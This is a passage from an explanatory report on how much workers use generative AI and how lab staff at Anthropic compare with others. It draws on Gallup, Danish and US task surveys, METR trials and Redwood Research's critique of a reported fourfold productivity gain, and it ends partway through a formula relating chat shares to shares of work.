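Some of the time that people saved could not have become output for their employer. In the Microsoft experiment, a licence reduced the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours, of which 0.3 hours, or nearly a quarter, fell outside regular working hours. Workers may highly value the extra free time in their evenings and weekends, but it gives the firm no extra working time.

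Saving time on one task can also fail to speed up the whole process. If a policy adviser drafts a briefing in one hour instead of two, but a committee approves briefings only once a week, the committee will not approve more of them. The department will benefit only if the adviser has something else worth doing in the spare hour, or if the department changes how the committee works. Dillon and colleagues expected larger effects once firms began to reorganise work around AI, which almost none had done in 2023. They also cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that widespread use of chatbots at work in Denmark had no measurable effect on earnings or working hours.

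The Australian Treasury estimated that a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence for a mid-level employee would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week for more valuable work, according to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*. British civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day, which over a five-day week would be ten times that amount if they spent all of it on such work, but the Government Digital Service could not identify how they spent it. In interviews at the Department for Business and Trade, some staff said they used the time for more strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

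## Why do some workers with access rarely use AI?

In August 2026, 49% of US employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI tools, but only 32% used AI at work at least a few times a week. The difference suggests that 17% of employees have AI tools but don't use them that often. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 32% work at organisations that have not integrated AI.

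Kemp reported that in February 2026, 41% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI and 28% used AI routinely, a gap of 13 points. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* uses the same survey but covers only organisations that make AI tools available. In these, routine use ranged from 46% among employees who manage nobody to 67% among leaders. Leaders are a small group, so the overall rate was probably about half. Half of 41% is about 20%, so roughly one employee in five had AI tools at work but did not use them routinely. The remaining routine users, 7% or 8% of all employees, must have been outside that 41%.

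This estimate is rough because an organisation can integrate AI without giving every employee access. Employees also answer only to the best of their knowledge, and since the third quarter of 2025 Gallup has let them say they don't know.

Access explains little of the difference in AI use between leaders and other staff. In the second quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 51% of leaders and 26% of employees who manage nobody used AI routinely, a gap of 25 points. In February, the gap was still 21 points in organisations that provided AI tools.

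### Managers, policies and plans

Kemp also compared employees by how they described their workplace. The table shows the share who use AI routinely, among employees whose organisations make tools available.

| Statement about the workplace | Strongly agree | Do not strongly agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI integrates well with our systems and processes | 88% | 55% |
| My manager actively supports using AI | 78% | 44% |
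| My organisation supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
| My organisation has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

Most employees don't have this kind of support. In May 2026, 36% of employees in organisations that had integrated AI strongly agreed that their manager supported its use. That was up from 28% in a 2025 survey that Kemp describes in *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption*. In August 2026, only 26% of all employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI.

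The figures on fit with existing systems probably come from a narrower group than the others, because even the lower one, 55%, is above the rate for managers (52%) and for employees who don't manage anyone. People who never use AI may not have answered this question, since they have little basis for judging. If so, the comparison is mostly between heavier and lighter users.

None of these comparisons shows that supportive managers cause people to use AI. A manager of analysts has more reason to encourage AI use than a manager of porters, and someone who uses AI every day has more chances to notice the encouragement. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used the same Gallup panel to compare employees of similar age, education and family status. Those who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to be routine users. But the comparison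 doesn't adjust for occupation, and Makridis points out that organisations may announce a strategy because their staff already use AI.

Whether employees report a clear strategy also depends partly on how their managers treat them. Makridis found that people who had received meaningful feedback in the past week were more likely to report a clear strategy, and suggested that employees infer it more from everyday conversations than from formal announcements.

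Fear of losing their jobs does not seem to stop workers from using AI. In the same data, employees who thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years were 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to use AI routinely.

### The reasons people give

When Gallup asked non-users in 2025 for their main reason, 44% said they did not believe AI could help with their work. Another 16% had no access to AI tools, 11% did not want to change how they worked, and 10% did not know how to use AI.

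In February 2026, Gallup asked only people whose organisations provide tools, and they could give several reasons.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Habit was the most common reason in 2026, but few people had called it their main reason a year earlier. The two surveys covered different groups, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that many people like their current way of working but would change it if they saw a clear benefit.

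Non-users differ most from infrequent users in their ethical objections and their doubts about usefulness. Privacy worries are almost as common among infrequent users as among non-users, so they may do more to limit how much people use AI than to stop them from trying it.

### The same task, but different workers

Surveys that ask workers why they rarely use AI depend on workers knowing their own reasons. The task data from the Real-Time Population Survey allow a different approach, because they include many people who do the same task, some with generative AI and some without.

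Suppose four workers each do the same four tasks and use AI in half of the 16 combinations of worker and task. If AI use depended only on the task, all four would use it for the same two tasks, whereas if it depended only on the worker, two would use it for all their tasks and the other two for none.

The real data are closer to the second case. Bick and colleagues analysed 55,634 combinations of worker and task, and tried to predict which ones involved generative AI. The task alone explained about 11% of the variation. Adding age, sex, race and education raised this to 13%, but adding a separate term for each individual raised it to 44%. Some people use AI for much of what they do and others for nothing, and their demographic characteristics explain little of this difference.

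The term for each individual captures everything that stays the same across a person's tasks, including their employer, their manager and whether anyone has bought them a licence, so this result is not evidence about personality. The term also captures habits in answering surveys, since someone who ticks every box will look like an enthusiastic user. More than half of the variation remains unexplained even with these terms.

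### Does experience with AI spread from one task to another?

Bick and colleagues suggest that part of the difference in how much individuals use AI comes from learning. Someone who has worked out how to prompt a chatbot for one task, and what it gets wrong, can more easily try it on the next. They tested this idea in three ways.

One test compares people who already used generative AI six months before the survey with people who started later. Workers do 4.7 of the listed tasks on average, and the earlier starters used AI for 0.4 more of them. This difference measures learning only if early and late starters of the same age, sex, occupation and number of tasks were equally inclined to use AI to begin with. That is hard to believe, because people who like new tools start sooner and probably also use them more widely. Bick and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

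Another test of whether experience with AI spreads from one task to another compares workers who share a task but differ in the rest of their jobs. Suppose two people both keep records. One also analyses data, for which many people use AI, and the other also greets visitors, for which hardly anyone does. If experience spreads, the first should be more likely to use AI for the records too. Bick and colleagues predicted each worker's AI use in their other tasks from how often other people use it for those tasks. When the predicted share of other tasks done with AI was 10 percentage points higher, the worker was 5 to 7 points more likely to use AI for the task in question.

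This test works only if, within a broad occupational group, people whose tasks suit AI are not also keener on it or better equipped to use it. Such groups contain quite different jobs, and a firm whose staff analyse a lot of data may buy everyone a licence. A record keeper there might then use AI because the firm provides it, without having learned anything from the data analysis. Comparing people within narrower occupations would reduce this problem, but their tasks are so similar that there is little variation left to study.

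The last test is whether using generative AI at work leads people to use it at home. With the same method of prediction, using it for work raised the chance of using it outside work by 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25 points. An employer's licence is a less plausible explanation for this result. But the test still assumes that people whose tasks suit AI would otherwise be no more likely than others to use it at home, and people who analyse data for a living may well be more comfortable with software in general.

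One would expect all three results if experience spreads, but also if people who are inclined to use AI tend to have jobs that suit it. The results therefore make learning plausible but don't show how large its effect is.

### What employers' encouragement adds in Denmark

The most detailed evidence on employers comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that seemed well suited to chatbots, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. The paper updates their *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), but both rely on a survey from November and December 2024, so the levels of use are two years old. The comparison between employers may be less out of date.

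The workers were in occupations chosen because chatbots should help with the work. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work at least once and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use but provided neither their own chatbot nor training, the shares were 76% and 18%. Where employers did all three, the shares were 93% and 28%, so nearly three quarters of these workers still did not use a chatbot every day.

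These comparisons adjust for occupation, age, gender and experience, but Humlum and Vestergaard call them descriptive. Two checks make the comparisons more convincing than the Gallup figures. The results hold among workers who do similar tasks within the same occupation, so they don't simply reflect employers encouraging AI where it is most useful. They also hold when coworkers, instead of the workers themselves, report what the employer does, which matters because people who use chatbots may be more likely to remember being encouraged.

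Firms of similar size, age and productivity also made quite different choices about encouraging AI use. Such characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation within occupations. In Microsoft's experiment with Copilot licences, use varied greatly between firms, which is consistent with employers having a strong influence.

### Why American workers use AI more than Europeans

Employers also seem to matter for differences between countries. In January and February 2026, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) asked workers in the United States and six European countries the same question about generative AI. In the United States, 43% said they used it for their job, compared with an average of 32% in the European countries, where rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom.

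Part of the gap between US and European use arises because Americans do different jobs. Bick and colleagues combined these results with a 2025 survey and estimated how much lower US use would be if American employees had each European country's mix of occupations, industries, firm sizes, ages, education and sex. On average, these differences accounted for 6.1 points of the 10.9-point gap. Occupation, industry and firm size mattered about twice as much as age, education and sex. Together, they explained the whole gap with Sweden but none of the gap with the United Kingdom.

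Whether the employer encourages AI use accounted for nearly all of the rest of the gap. With encouragement included, the measured differences explained more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries and 67% in the United Kingdom. Among workers who had received neither tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10% if not. Among workers whose employer provided tools but no encouragement, 21% used AI. Training made no difference once Bick and colleagues took encouragement and tools into account.

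In the United States, 42% of employees had both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. American firms were also more likely to reward and promote people for performance, and workers at such firms used AI more. But this link disappeared among workers with the same encouragement, tools and training, so rewarding performance doesn't seem to increase AI use on its own.

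Within each country, workers' demographics, jobs and firm size explained 16–19% of the variation in who used AI. Adding employer encouragement raised this to 42–47%. Much of the apparent difference between individuals in the task data may therefore be a difference between employers. This result is also only a correlation, and it relies on workers' own reports of encouragement, which weren't checked against their coworkers' reports as they were in the Danish study. Employers may also encourage AI more in countries where their staff already use it.

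### Forbidden, unsuitable or just early?

Rules on confidential data and liability could explain low use in some kinds of work. Among Americans who prescribe medical treatments or devices, 5% use generative AI for it, compared with the 26% predicted from exposure scores. Among those who evaluate patients' or clients' conditions, 4% use it for that task, compared with a predicted 18%. But outright bans were already rare in Denmark in late 2024, when only about 6% of workers in the 11 occupations said their employer prohibited chatbots. Use can also be high in work with confidential subject matter. Half of the Americans who research laws and precedents use generative AI for it, well above the predicted 28%. Rules therefore probably limit use in particular tasks, especially in healthcare, more than they limit it across the whole workforce.

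Poor fit with the work is a better explanation for people who never use AI, many of whom drive, clean or care for patients. It explains less about office workers, since a worker's detailed occupation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in who uses generative AI. Fit may matter more than this, because two people who both "prepare reports" can produce very different documents, and AI may suit only one of them. But people who have never tried a tool can misjudge it. American non-users are less likely than European ones to say that AI isn't useful for their job, which could mean that encouragement changes what people think AI can do.

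There is good evidence that low use is temporary for some workers. Makridis followed the same employees between 2023 and early 2026. From one survey to the next, 28% of occasional users became routine users, while 17% stopped or nearly stopped. Of those who used AI once a year or less, 25% moved up to occasional or routine use. Routine use was more stable, with 77% of routine users remaining at that level.

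If these rates stayed the same indefinitely, routine use would level off at about 43% of employees, because people would be giving it up as fast as others took it up. About 31% would still use AI once a year or less. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since the rates are averages over a period when both the tools and employers' policies changed. But it shows that use can grow quickly without eventually reaching everyone who has access.

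## How does AI use inside the labs compare with use elsewhere?

Workers use AI more when their employer encourages it and they have good tools that suit their work. Few employers meet all these conditions as fully as an AI lab, and lab staff use AI far more than most people. But the published figures exaggerate the difference because they compare programmers with the whole workforce. They also compare a share of work with a share of hours. When technical workers outside the labs answer similar questions, they report only somewhat smaller gains.

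Nearly all the evidence from inside the labs comes from Anthropic, so it is unclear how far the results apply to OpenAI or Google. METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, lists earlier surveys of engineers and researchers like those at major AI companies, and all of them are Anthropic's except one of METR's own.

### What Anthropic's staff reported in August 2025

The figure of about 60% for Anthropic's staff is rounded. The 132 engineers and researchers who took part reported using Claude in an average of 59% of their work, and recalled using it in 28% a year earlier.

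The survey respondents were not a random sample. Anthropic posted the survey in several internal Slack channels, which brought in 68 responses. It also picked 20 varied teams and messaged 207 people directly, of whom 64 replied (31%). Anthropic acknowledges that people who were especially engaged with Claude, or had strong opinions about it, may have been more likely to respond. Usage among the 143 who didn't reply is unknown, but if they used Claude in 40% of their work and the 64 who replied averaged 59%, the average for all 207 would be 46%.

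Respondents also had reasons to give flattering answers. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the first question on its form asked for their name.

Respondents chose from bands 20 points wide. If Anthropic used the midpoint of each band, the true average could be up to 10 points higher or lower. The comparison with a year earlier is even less precise, because the question about the past covered "Claude/other AI tools" while the one about the present covered only Claude. The 59% therefore leaves out work done with other tools. Anyone who had joined Anthropic during the year also had to describe their use in a previous job.

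Although Claude was involved in most of their work, more than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some took the phrase to mean work that needs no checking, and others took it to mean work that needs only a light check. An engineer might use Claude to find every bug she fixes in a week but read and test each fix herself. Claude would be involved in all of her debugging, but she would have fully delegated none of it. The 59% is therefore the share of work that involves Claude, which is much larger than the share it does alone.

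The survey was about programming. The most common daily uses were fixing errors in code (55% of respondents), understanding existing code (42%) and building new features (37%). Apart from an open question about other tasks, it had no questions about email, slides or meetings, which many office workers use an AI assistant for.

On average, respondents said Claude made them 50% more productive, and they recalled a 20% gain a year earlier. 14% said it more than doubled their productivity. If they also spent 59% of their time using Claude, they must have been about 85% more productive during that time, since 0.41 + 0.59 × 1.85 is about 1.5. By comparison, users in the Real-Time Population Survey estimated in spring 2026 that an hour with generative AI saved them about 21 minutes, a gain of 35%.

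Part of the difference may come from work that people would not have done without AI. Anthropic's respondents estimated that such work made up 27% of what they did with Claude, or about 16% of all their work. It included nice-to-have tools and minor repairs that people would normally put off. This work counts as output, but it may be worth less than the work they would have done anyway.

Anthropic reports that its engineers merged 67% more code changes per day when the company adopted Claude Code, a coding agent. An agent is AI software that carries out the steps of a task, such as editing files and running programs, without a new prompt for each one. A count of merged changes is better evidence than memory, but it doesn't confirm the 50% figure because a change can be large or trivial.

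Anthropic also analysed 200,000 records of Claude Code sessions. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from about 10 to 21, while the number of user messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Engineers could therefore use Claude in more of their work without spending more time prompting it.

### From 50% more to four times as much

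In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that staff had been using since late February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much output as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, gives a geometric mean of about four as well. A geometric mean is less affected by extreme answers than an ordinary average.

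Staff had reported a 50% gain only seven months before. The models had improved a great deal, but the survey questions also differed. The highest answer available in 2025 was "more than 100%", so someone who thought Claude had quadrupled their output could not have reported that. The 2025 survey also included more people from product teams. The two results therefore show that reported gains grew, but not by how much.

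Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases. In a separate survey, it asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Only one thought so, and four others saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the software around it. The main weaknesses they reported in the model included managing vague week-long tasks and checking its own work.

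Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code that engineers never merge. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that such shares are a poor measure of productivity, partly because they depend on what counts as code and nobody knows how to convert them into a speed-up. An engineer who must still decide what to build and review the result isn't five times as productive when Claude writes 80% of the lines.

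### What "four times" could mean

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also objected to reading the fourfold gain literally. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several things that respondents could have meant.

In the most demanding sense, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic is as well off with AI as it would be if every technical employee had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. In a weaker sense, it means that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. Respondents might also have used a still weaker sense, thinking only of the tasks for which they use AI.

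For example, suppose an engineer spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week writing code with Claude that would have taken 32 hours by hand, and AI doesn't affect her other 32 hours of work. She could correctly say that Claude makes her four times as productive at coding. But without it, the week's work would have taken 64 hours, so it makes her only 1.6 times as productive overall.

Redwood Research guesses that, under the strictest definition, the gain was about 1.55-fold, or 1.75-fold for research engineering alone. It has low confidence in this estimate, which is not based on a survey. Its reasons for doubting a literal fourfold gain are stronger, because a gain that large would have visible consequences.

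It assumes that AI research speeds up in proportion to labour to the power of 0.55, if computing power for experiments stays the same. Four times the labour would then make research about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). Redwood Research attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. On the same assumptions, doubling the pace of overall progress would take a little over five times the labour.

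Anthropic agrees that a fourfold gain would not double the pace of progress, since computing power also limits research. But it estimates that doubling the pace would take a roughly 40-fold gain, about ten times what it observed. Redwood Research finds this very hard to believe if "productivity" is used in its strictest sense. The two estimates are easier to reconcile if staff were reporting something weaker, such as faster work on particular tasks.

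According to Anthropic's later description of the poll, respondents were supposed to compare output on projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude low-value extra work. This settles part of the dispute, but the description doesn't show whether respondents also considered the parts of their job that AI had not changed.

### Technical workers outside the labs

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The survey asked separately about speed and value.

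To measure speed, respondents estimated how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. They also answered three questions about value, such as how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, or how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire. The median answers to these ranged from 1.4 to 2.

METR illustrates the difference with someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The rest of their work takes as long as before. This person's speed gain is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, even if the website was of little use. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys also think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, and therefore overstate the gain.

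The threefold speed gain is not far below the fourfold gain reported in a survey at Anthropic at about the same time. The estimates for 2025 are closer. METR's respondents put their value gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. If it grew at a steady rate, it would have been between 1.5 and 1.6 in August 2025, when Anthropic's staff reported getting 1.5 times as much done. The questions differed, and METR's respondents gave their 2025 figure from memory, so the close match is partly luck. Still, lab staff don't seem to have reported much larger gains than heavy AI users elsewhere.

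METR's sample was not typical of technical workers either. METR recruited participants mostly through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. About 70% of participants were paid an average of $200. People who chose to finish a long survey about AI may well have been unusually interested in AI.

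METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may know from earlier research that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and correct for it. But they may also correct too much, or do work that AI helps with less. METR thinks the first explanation is slightly more likely.

It also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

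### Developers who felt faster but were slower

The earlier research was a METR trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them roughly 20% faster, so their estimates were too favourable by about 40 percentage points.

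AI tools have improved so much that this result is out of date as a measure of what they can do. It still matters because skilled people misjudged whether the tools helped or hindered their own work.

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up study with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both margins of error include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger.

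Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so those who expected to gain most from it stayed out of the trial. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged some. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

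Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to record. For these reasons, METR considers the follow-up very weak evidence of how much AI speeds people up. Trials like this can now understate the gains, and surveys probably overstate them.

### Agents, and lab staff who do not write code

A newer company-wide Anthropic study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August 2026, agents directed by employees ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

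These ratios can't be compared with work hours assisted, which never exceed 100% however many agents a worker runs. Suppose an engineer runs six agents throughout an eight-hour day, for a total of 48 agent hours. She spends three hours giving them instructions and reading their results, and the other five in meetings and on tasks she does without AI. Her ratio is six to one, but she used AI for three of her eight hours, or 37.5%.

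The Korean summary also reports that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. If the ratio includes this waiting, agents worked for only about 1.2 of the six agent hours.

Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A high ratio might reflect poor management if people start agents whose results they never read.

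Employees outside the technical teams also use agents heavily. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that reading everything their agents wrote would take these employees half their working week. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, describes an administrative assistant who built an agent to manage schedules and sort email. People elsewhere also use AI assistants for this kind of office work, but this agent works without a prompt for every message.

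The study finds that Anthropic closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as agents spread through the company. Lawyers and staff who pay suppliers' bills also produced more, according to the Chinese report. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools.

This comparison rules out the possibility that Anthropic simply hired more productive people. But the company tripled in size within a year, and a salesperson whose product is in such demand would probably close more sales even without AI. A better comparison for engineers is between 192 who adopted agents and 74 who did not. The adopters' code output grew much more, and they deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, and those with the most suitable work may have started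 first.

Heavy use of AI has not reduced time spent in meetings. The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Building tools for agents and supervising them grew from 10% to 22% of work, according to the Korean summary. Meeting time did not fall in Microsoft's trial at 66 firms either.

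### Comparing like with like

The best figures from outside the labs for this comparison are AI-assisted work hours, broken down by occupation. The table shows the series by Bick and colleagues for computer and mathematical occupations and for business and financial operations, which includes accountants and management analysts.

| Quarter | Computer and mathematical | Business and financial operations |
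|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Q1 2025 | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Q2 2025 | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Q3 2025 | 10.4% | 6.1% |
| Q4 2025 | 9.7% | 7.5% |
| Q1 2026 | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 15.1% | 8.4% |

The samples are small, so figures for a single quarter can be unreliable. For example, the second series shows business and finance workers halving their use of AI in early 2025 and then doubling it again, which surely didn't happen. But computer workers had the highest use in every quarter. In spring 2026, they used generative AI for about six hours of a 40-hour week, compared with a little over three hours in business and finance and two and a half among all workers.

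These series allow comparisons between Anthropic's staff and more similar workers at about the same time. The next table shows how the gap changes depending on the comparison used.

| Comparison | Anthropic's staff | Other workers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work against share of hours, all US workers, 2025 | 59% | 4–5% | 12–15 |
| The same, computer occupations only, Q3 2025 | 59% | 10.4% | 6 |
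| Daily users, against the technology industry, late 2025 | at least 55% | 31% | 1.8 or more |
| Reported speed or output gain, early 2026 | 4 times | 3 times | 1.3 |

Occupation has the clearest effect on this comparison. Computer workers use generative AI for roughly twice as large a share of their hours as the average worker, so comparing lab staff with computer workers instead of all workers cuts the ratio of lab use to use elsewhere by about half.

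The date also affects the comparison. In computer occupations, the share of hours assisted by AI rose by nearly half between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Comparing Anthropic's 2025 result with the later figure of 15.1% would give a ratio of about four instead of six, understating how unusual the lab was.

The effect of the measure is harder to estimate because Anthropic didn't ask its staff how many hours they used Claude, but the answer bands in the Real-Time Population Survey give some idea of the possible range. Someone with a 40-hour week who used AI every workday would count as using it for 31% of their time if they used it for one to four hours a day, and 75% if they used it for more than four. If all of Anthropic's respondents fell into these two groups, their average would be between three and seven times the 10.4% for computer workers. The difference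 in measure could therefore account for anywhere from none to half of the remaining gap.

Comparing daily use avoids this problem because both figures are shares of people. In August 2025, 55% of Anthropic's respondents used Claude for debugging every day, so at least that many used it daily. In late 2025, 31% of employees in the technology industry told Gallup that they used AI daily. If all of Anthropic's respondents used Claude daily, their share would be just over three times Gallup's figure. Gallup's figure also includes people who don't write code, which widens the gap.

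Better tools probably explain little of the gap in August 2025, when Anthropic staff's most capable models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which customers could also use. Better tools matter more in 2026, because Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to only a few outside organisations. The difference between METR's threefold gain and Anthropic's fourfold gain is the nearest thing to an estimate of their effect, but it also reflects different questions, samples and employers, and the data can't separate these factors.

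The effect of self-selection can't be quantified either. Enthusiastic staff may have been more likely to answer Anthropic's survey, which would make its figures too high. People who like using AI may also be more likely to work for an AI lab, in which case the figures could be right about the lab but a poor guide to what would happen at another company with the same tools.

The labs may also have an advantage in how they organise their work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic has already done much of this, while many other employers have only given workers licences for AI tools.

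Asking lab staff and other workers the same questions would at least remove the difference in how use is measured. For a report titled *The AI expectations gap*, Anthropic compared survey answers from 1,334 employees with a poll of 10,980 US adults, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). To measure productivity, METR has proposed repeating its own survey inside major AI companies. It recommends prioritizing answers from managers or productivity researchers, which may be less biased about the value of the work than answers from the staff who do it.

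## Why do the labs' customer records differ from worker surveys?

The statistics AI labs publish on how their customers use AI differ from the results of worker surveys. In surveys, workers say they use AI mostly for writing and search. But *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that 34% of conversations in November 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's service for individual users, involved programming or other computer and mathematical work.

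The labs' records and the worker surveys can both be right, because the labs count chats and the surveys count people. A programmer who starts 50 chats a week adds as much to a lab's figures as 50 people who start one each. The labs also label most chats without knowing the user's job, and their customers are not typical of the workforce.

### How a conversation becomes a statistic

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each take a random sample of chats and use an AI model to match the text of each chat to a task in O*NET. The Real-Time Population Survey instead starts with the worker's occupation.

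*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) describes how this works at OpenAI. A model first checks whether a message is about work. It then picks one of O*NET's broad work activities for the message, such as "Edit written materials or documents", using up to nine earlier messages from the same conversation for context. Finally, it chooses a more detailed activity from that category or from the five most similar ones.

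OpenAI labels single messages, but Anthropic and Microsoft label whole conversations. Bick and colleagues add that when Microsoft matches a conversation to several activities, it divides the conversation's weight equally among them. Microsoft's sample is also older. According to Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, it consists of about 200,000 Copilot conversations from September 2024. These come from Microsoft's public chatbot, not the office assistant that employers tested in trials.

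Suppose an account manager at the invented brokerage asks an assistant for a letter to a client, then for a shorter version, then for a friendlier ending. Her fourth message asks what a term in the client's policy means. OpenAI could sample any of the four messages, so this conversation has four chances to enter its data, three as writing and one as a request for information. Anthropic would count one conversation, probably as writing. Microsoft might count half a conversation as writing and half as gathering information.

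Counting messages instead of conversations gives longer exchanges more weight. Anthropic reports that when people produce a blog post or article in Claude's chat and office tools, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single prompt. Counting messages would therefore give that median conversation 13 times the weight of the Claude Code session.

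Anthropic also publishes figures for its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Claude. An online shop might use it to sort every customer email without any employee typing a prompt. The API figures therefore reflect what businesses automate more than how many workers use AI.

### What customers use AI for at work

Most Claude conversations on weekdays are for work or coursework, and about 35% are for personal use. At weekends, personal use rises to just under 50%. Among work conversations, 20% produce a document or report, 9% an explanation, 7% a draft email, and 6% an analysis or summary.

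The 7% for email can be consistent with the Census Bureau's finding that 32% of workers use AI to write communications, documentation or instructions, because the 7% is a share of conversations, not workers. If ten people each start 14 work conversations a week and each use one of them to draft an email, email accounts for 7% of their conversations even though all ten use AI for it.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers the free and paid ChatGPT plans that people manage themselves. Writing and technical help are more common in work messages than in other messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT perform a task or produce something, such as code or an edited text. Outside work, they mostly ask for information.

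OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives separate figures for organisations that buy accounts for their staff, with data up to June 2026 and a sample of more than 10 million messages. Writing is the most common use of ChatGPT in these organisations, as it is in surveys of workers. However, nearly 75% of messages to agents are about coding or about operating systems and other agents.

Use also varies by department. OpenAI reports that IT and security staff ask how to do something in 60% of their ChatGPT messages, and that almost half of the messages from software and data teams are about coding. Only a tenth of messages from finance staff are about analysis and calculation.

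Some of OpenAI's enterprise figures measure how much text models produce, counted in tokens (short pieces of text). Codex, OpenAI's agent, produced 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers used in June 2026, but its share of requests may be much smaller. If an employee gets ten chat answers of 500 tokens each and gives an agent one job that produces 10,000 tokens, the agent accounts for two thirds of the tokens but only one of the 11 requests.

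The same measure shows a growing gap between organisations. In June, the 10% of enterprise customers with the heaviest use generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January. Much of the increase is probably due to the leading firms switching from chat to agents, which need far more text for each task.

OpenAI also reports that the number of enterprise legal staff using Codex each week has grown 108-fold since February, compared with fivefold among engineers. Engineers started much earlier, so these multiples are a poor guide to which group now has more users. For example, 108-fold growth from 10 legal staff to 1,080 would add far fewer people than fivefold growth from 10,000 engineers to 50,000.

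Businesses that reach Claude through the API use it even more for technical work. In November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 46% of this traffic, according to Appel and colleagues. Office and administrative tasks made up 13%, three percentage points more than in August. Appel and colleagues suggest that businesses increasingly use Claude to automate routine work such as managing email and processing documents.

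### Why a task's share of chats is not its share of work

Bick and colleagues set out how chat shares relate to what workers do. The number of chats about a task depends on how much of all work the task makes up, what share of that work people do with AI, and how many chats each instance takes. Dividing by the total for all tasks gives the task's share of chats:

share of chats = (share of work × adoption rate × chats per instance) ÷ total for all tasks

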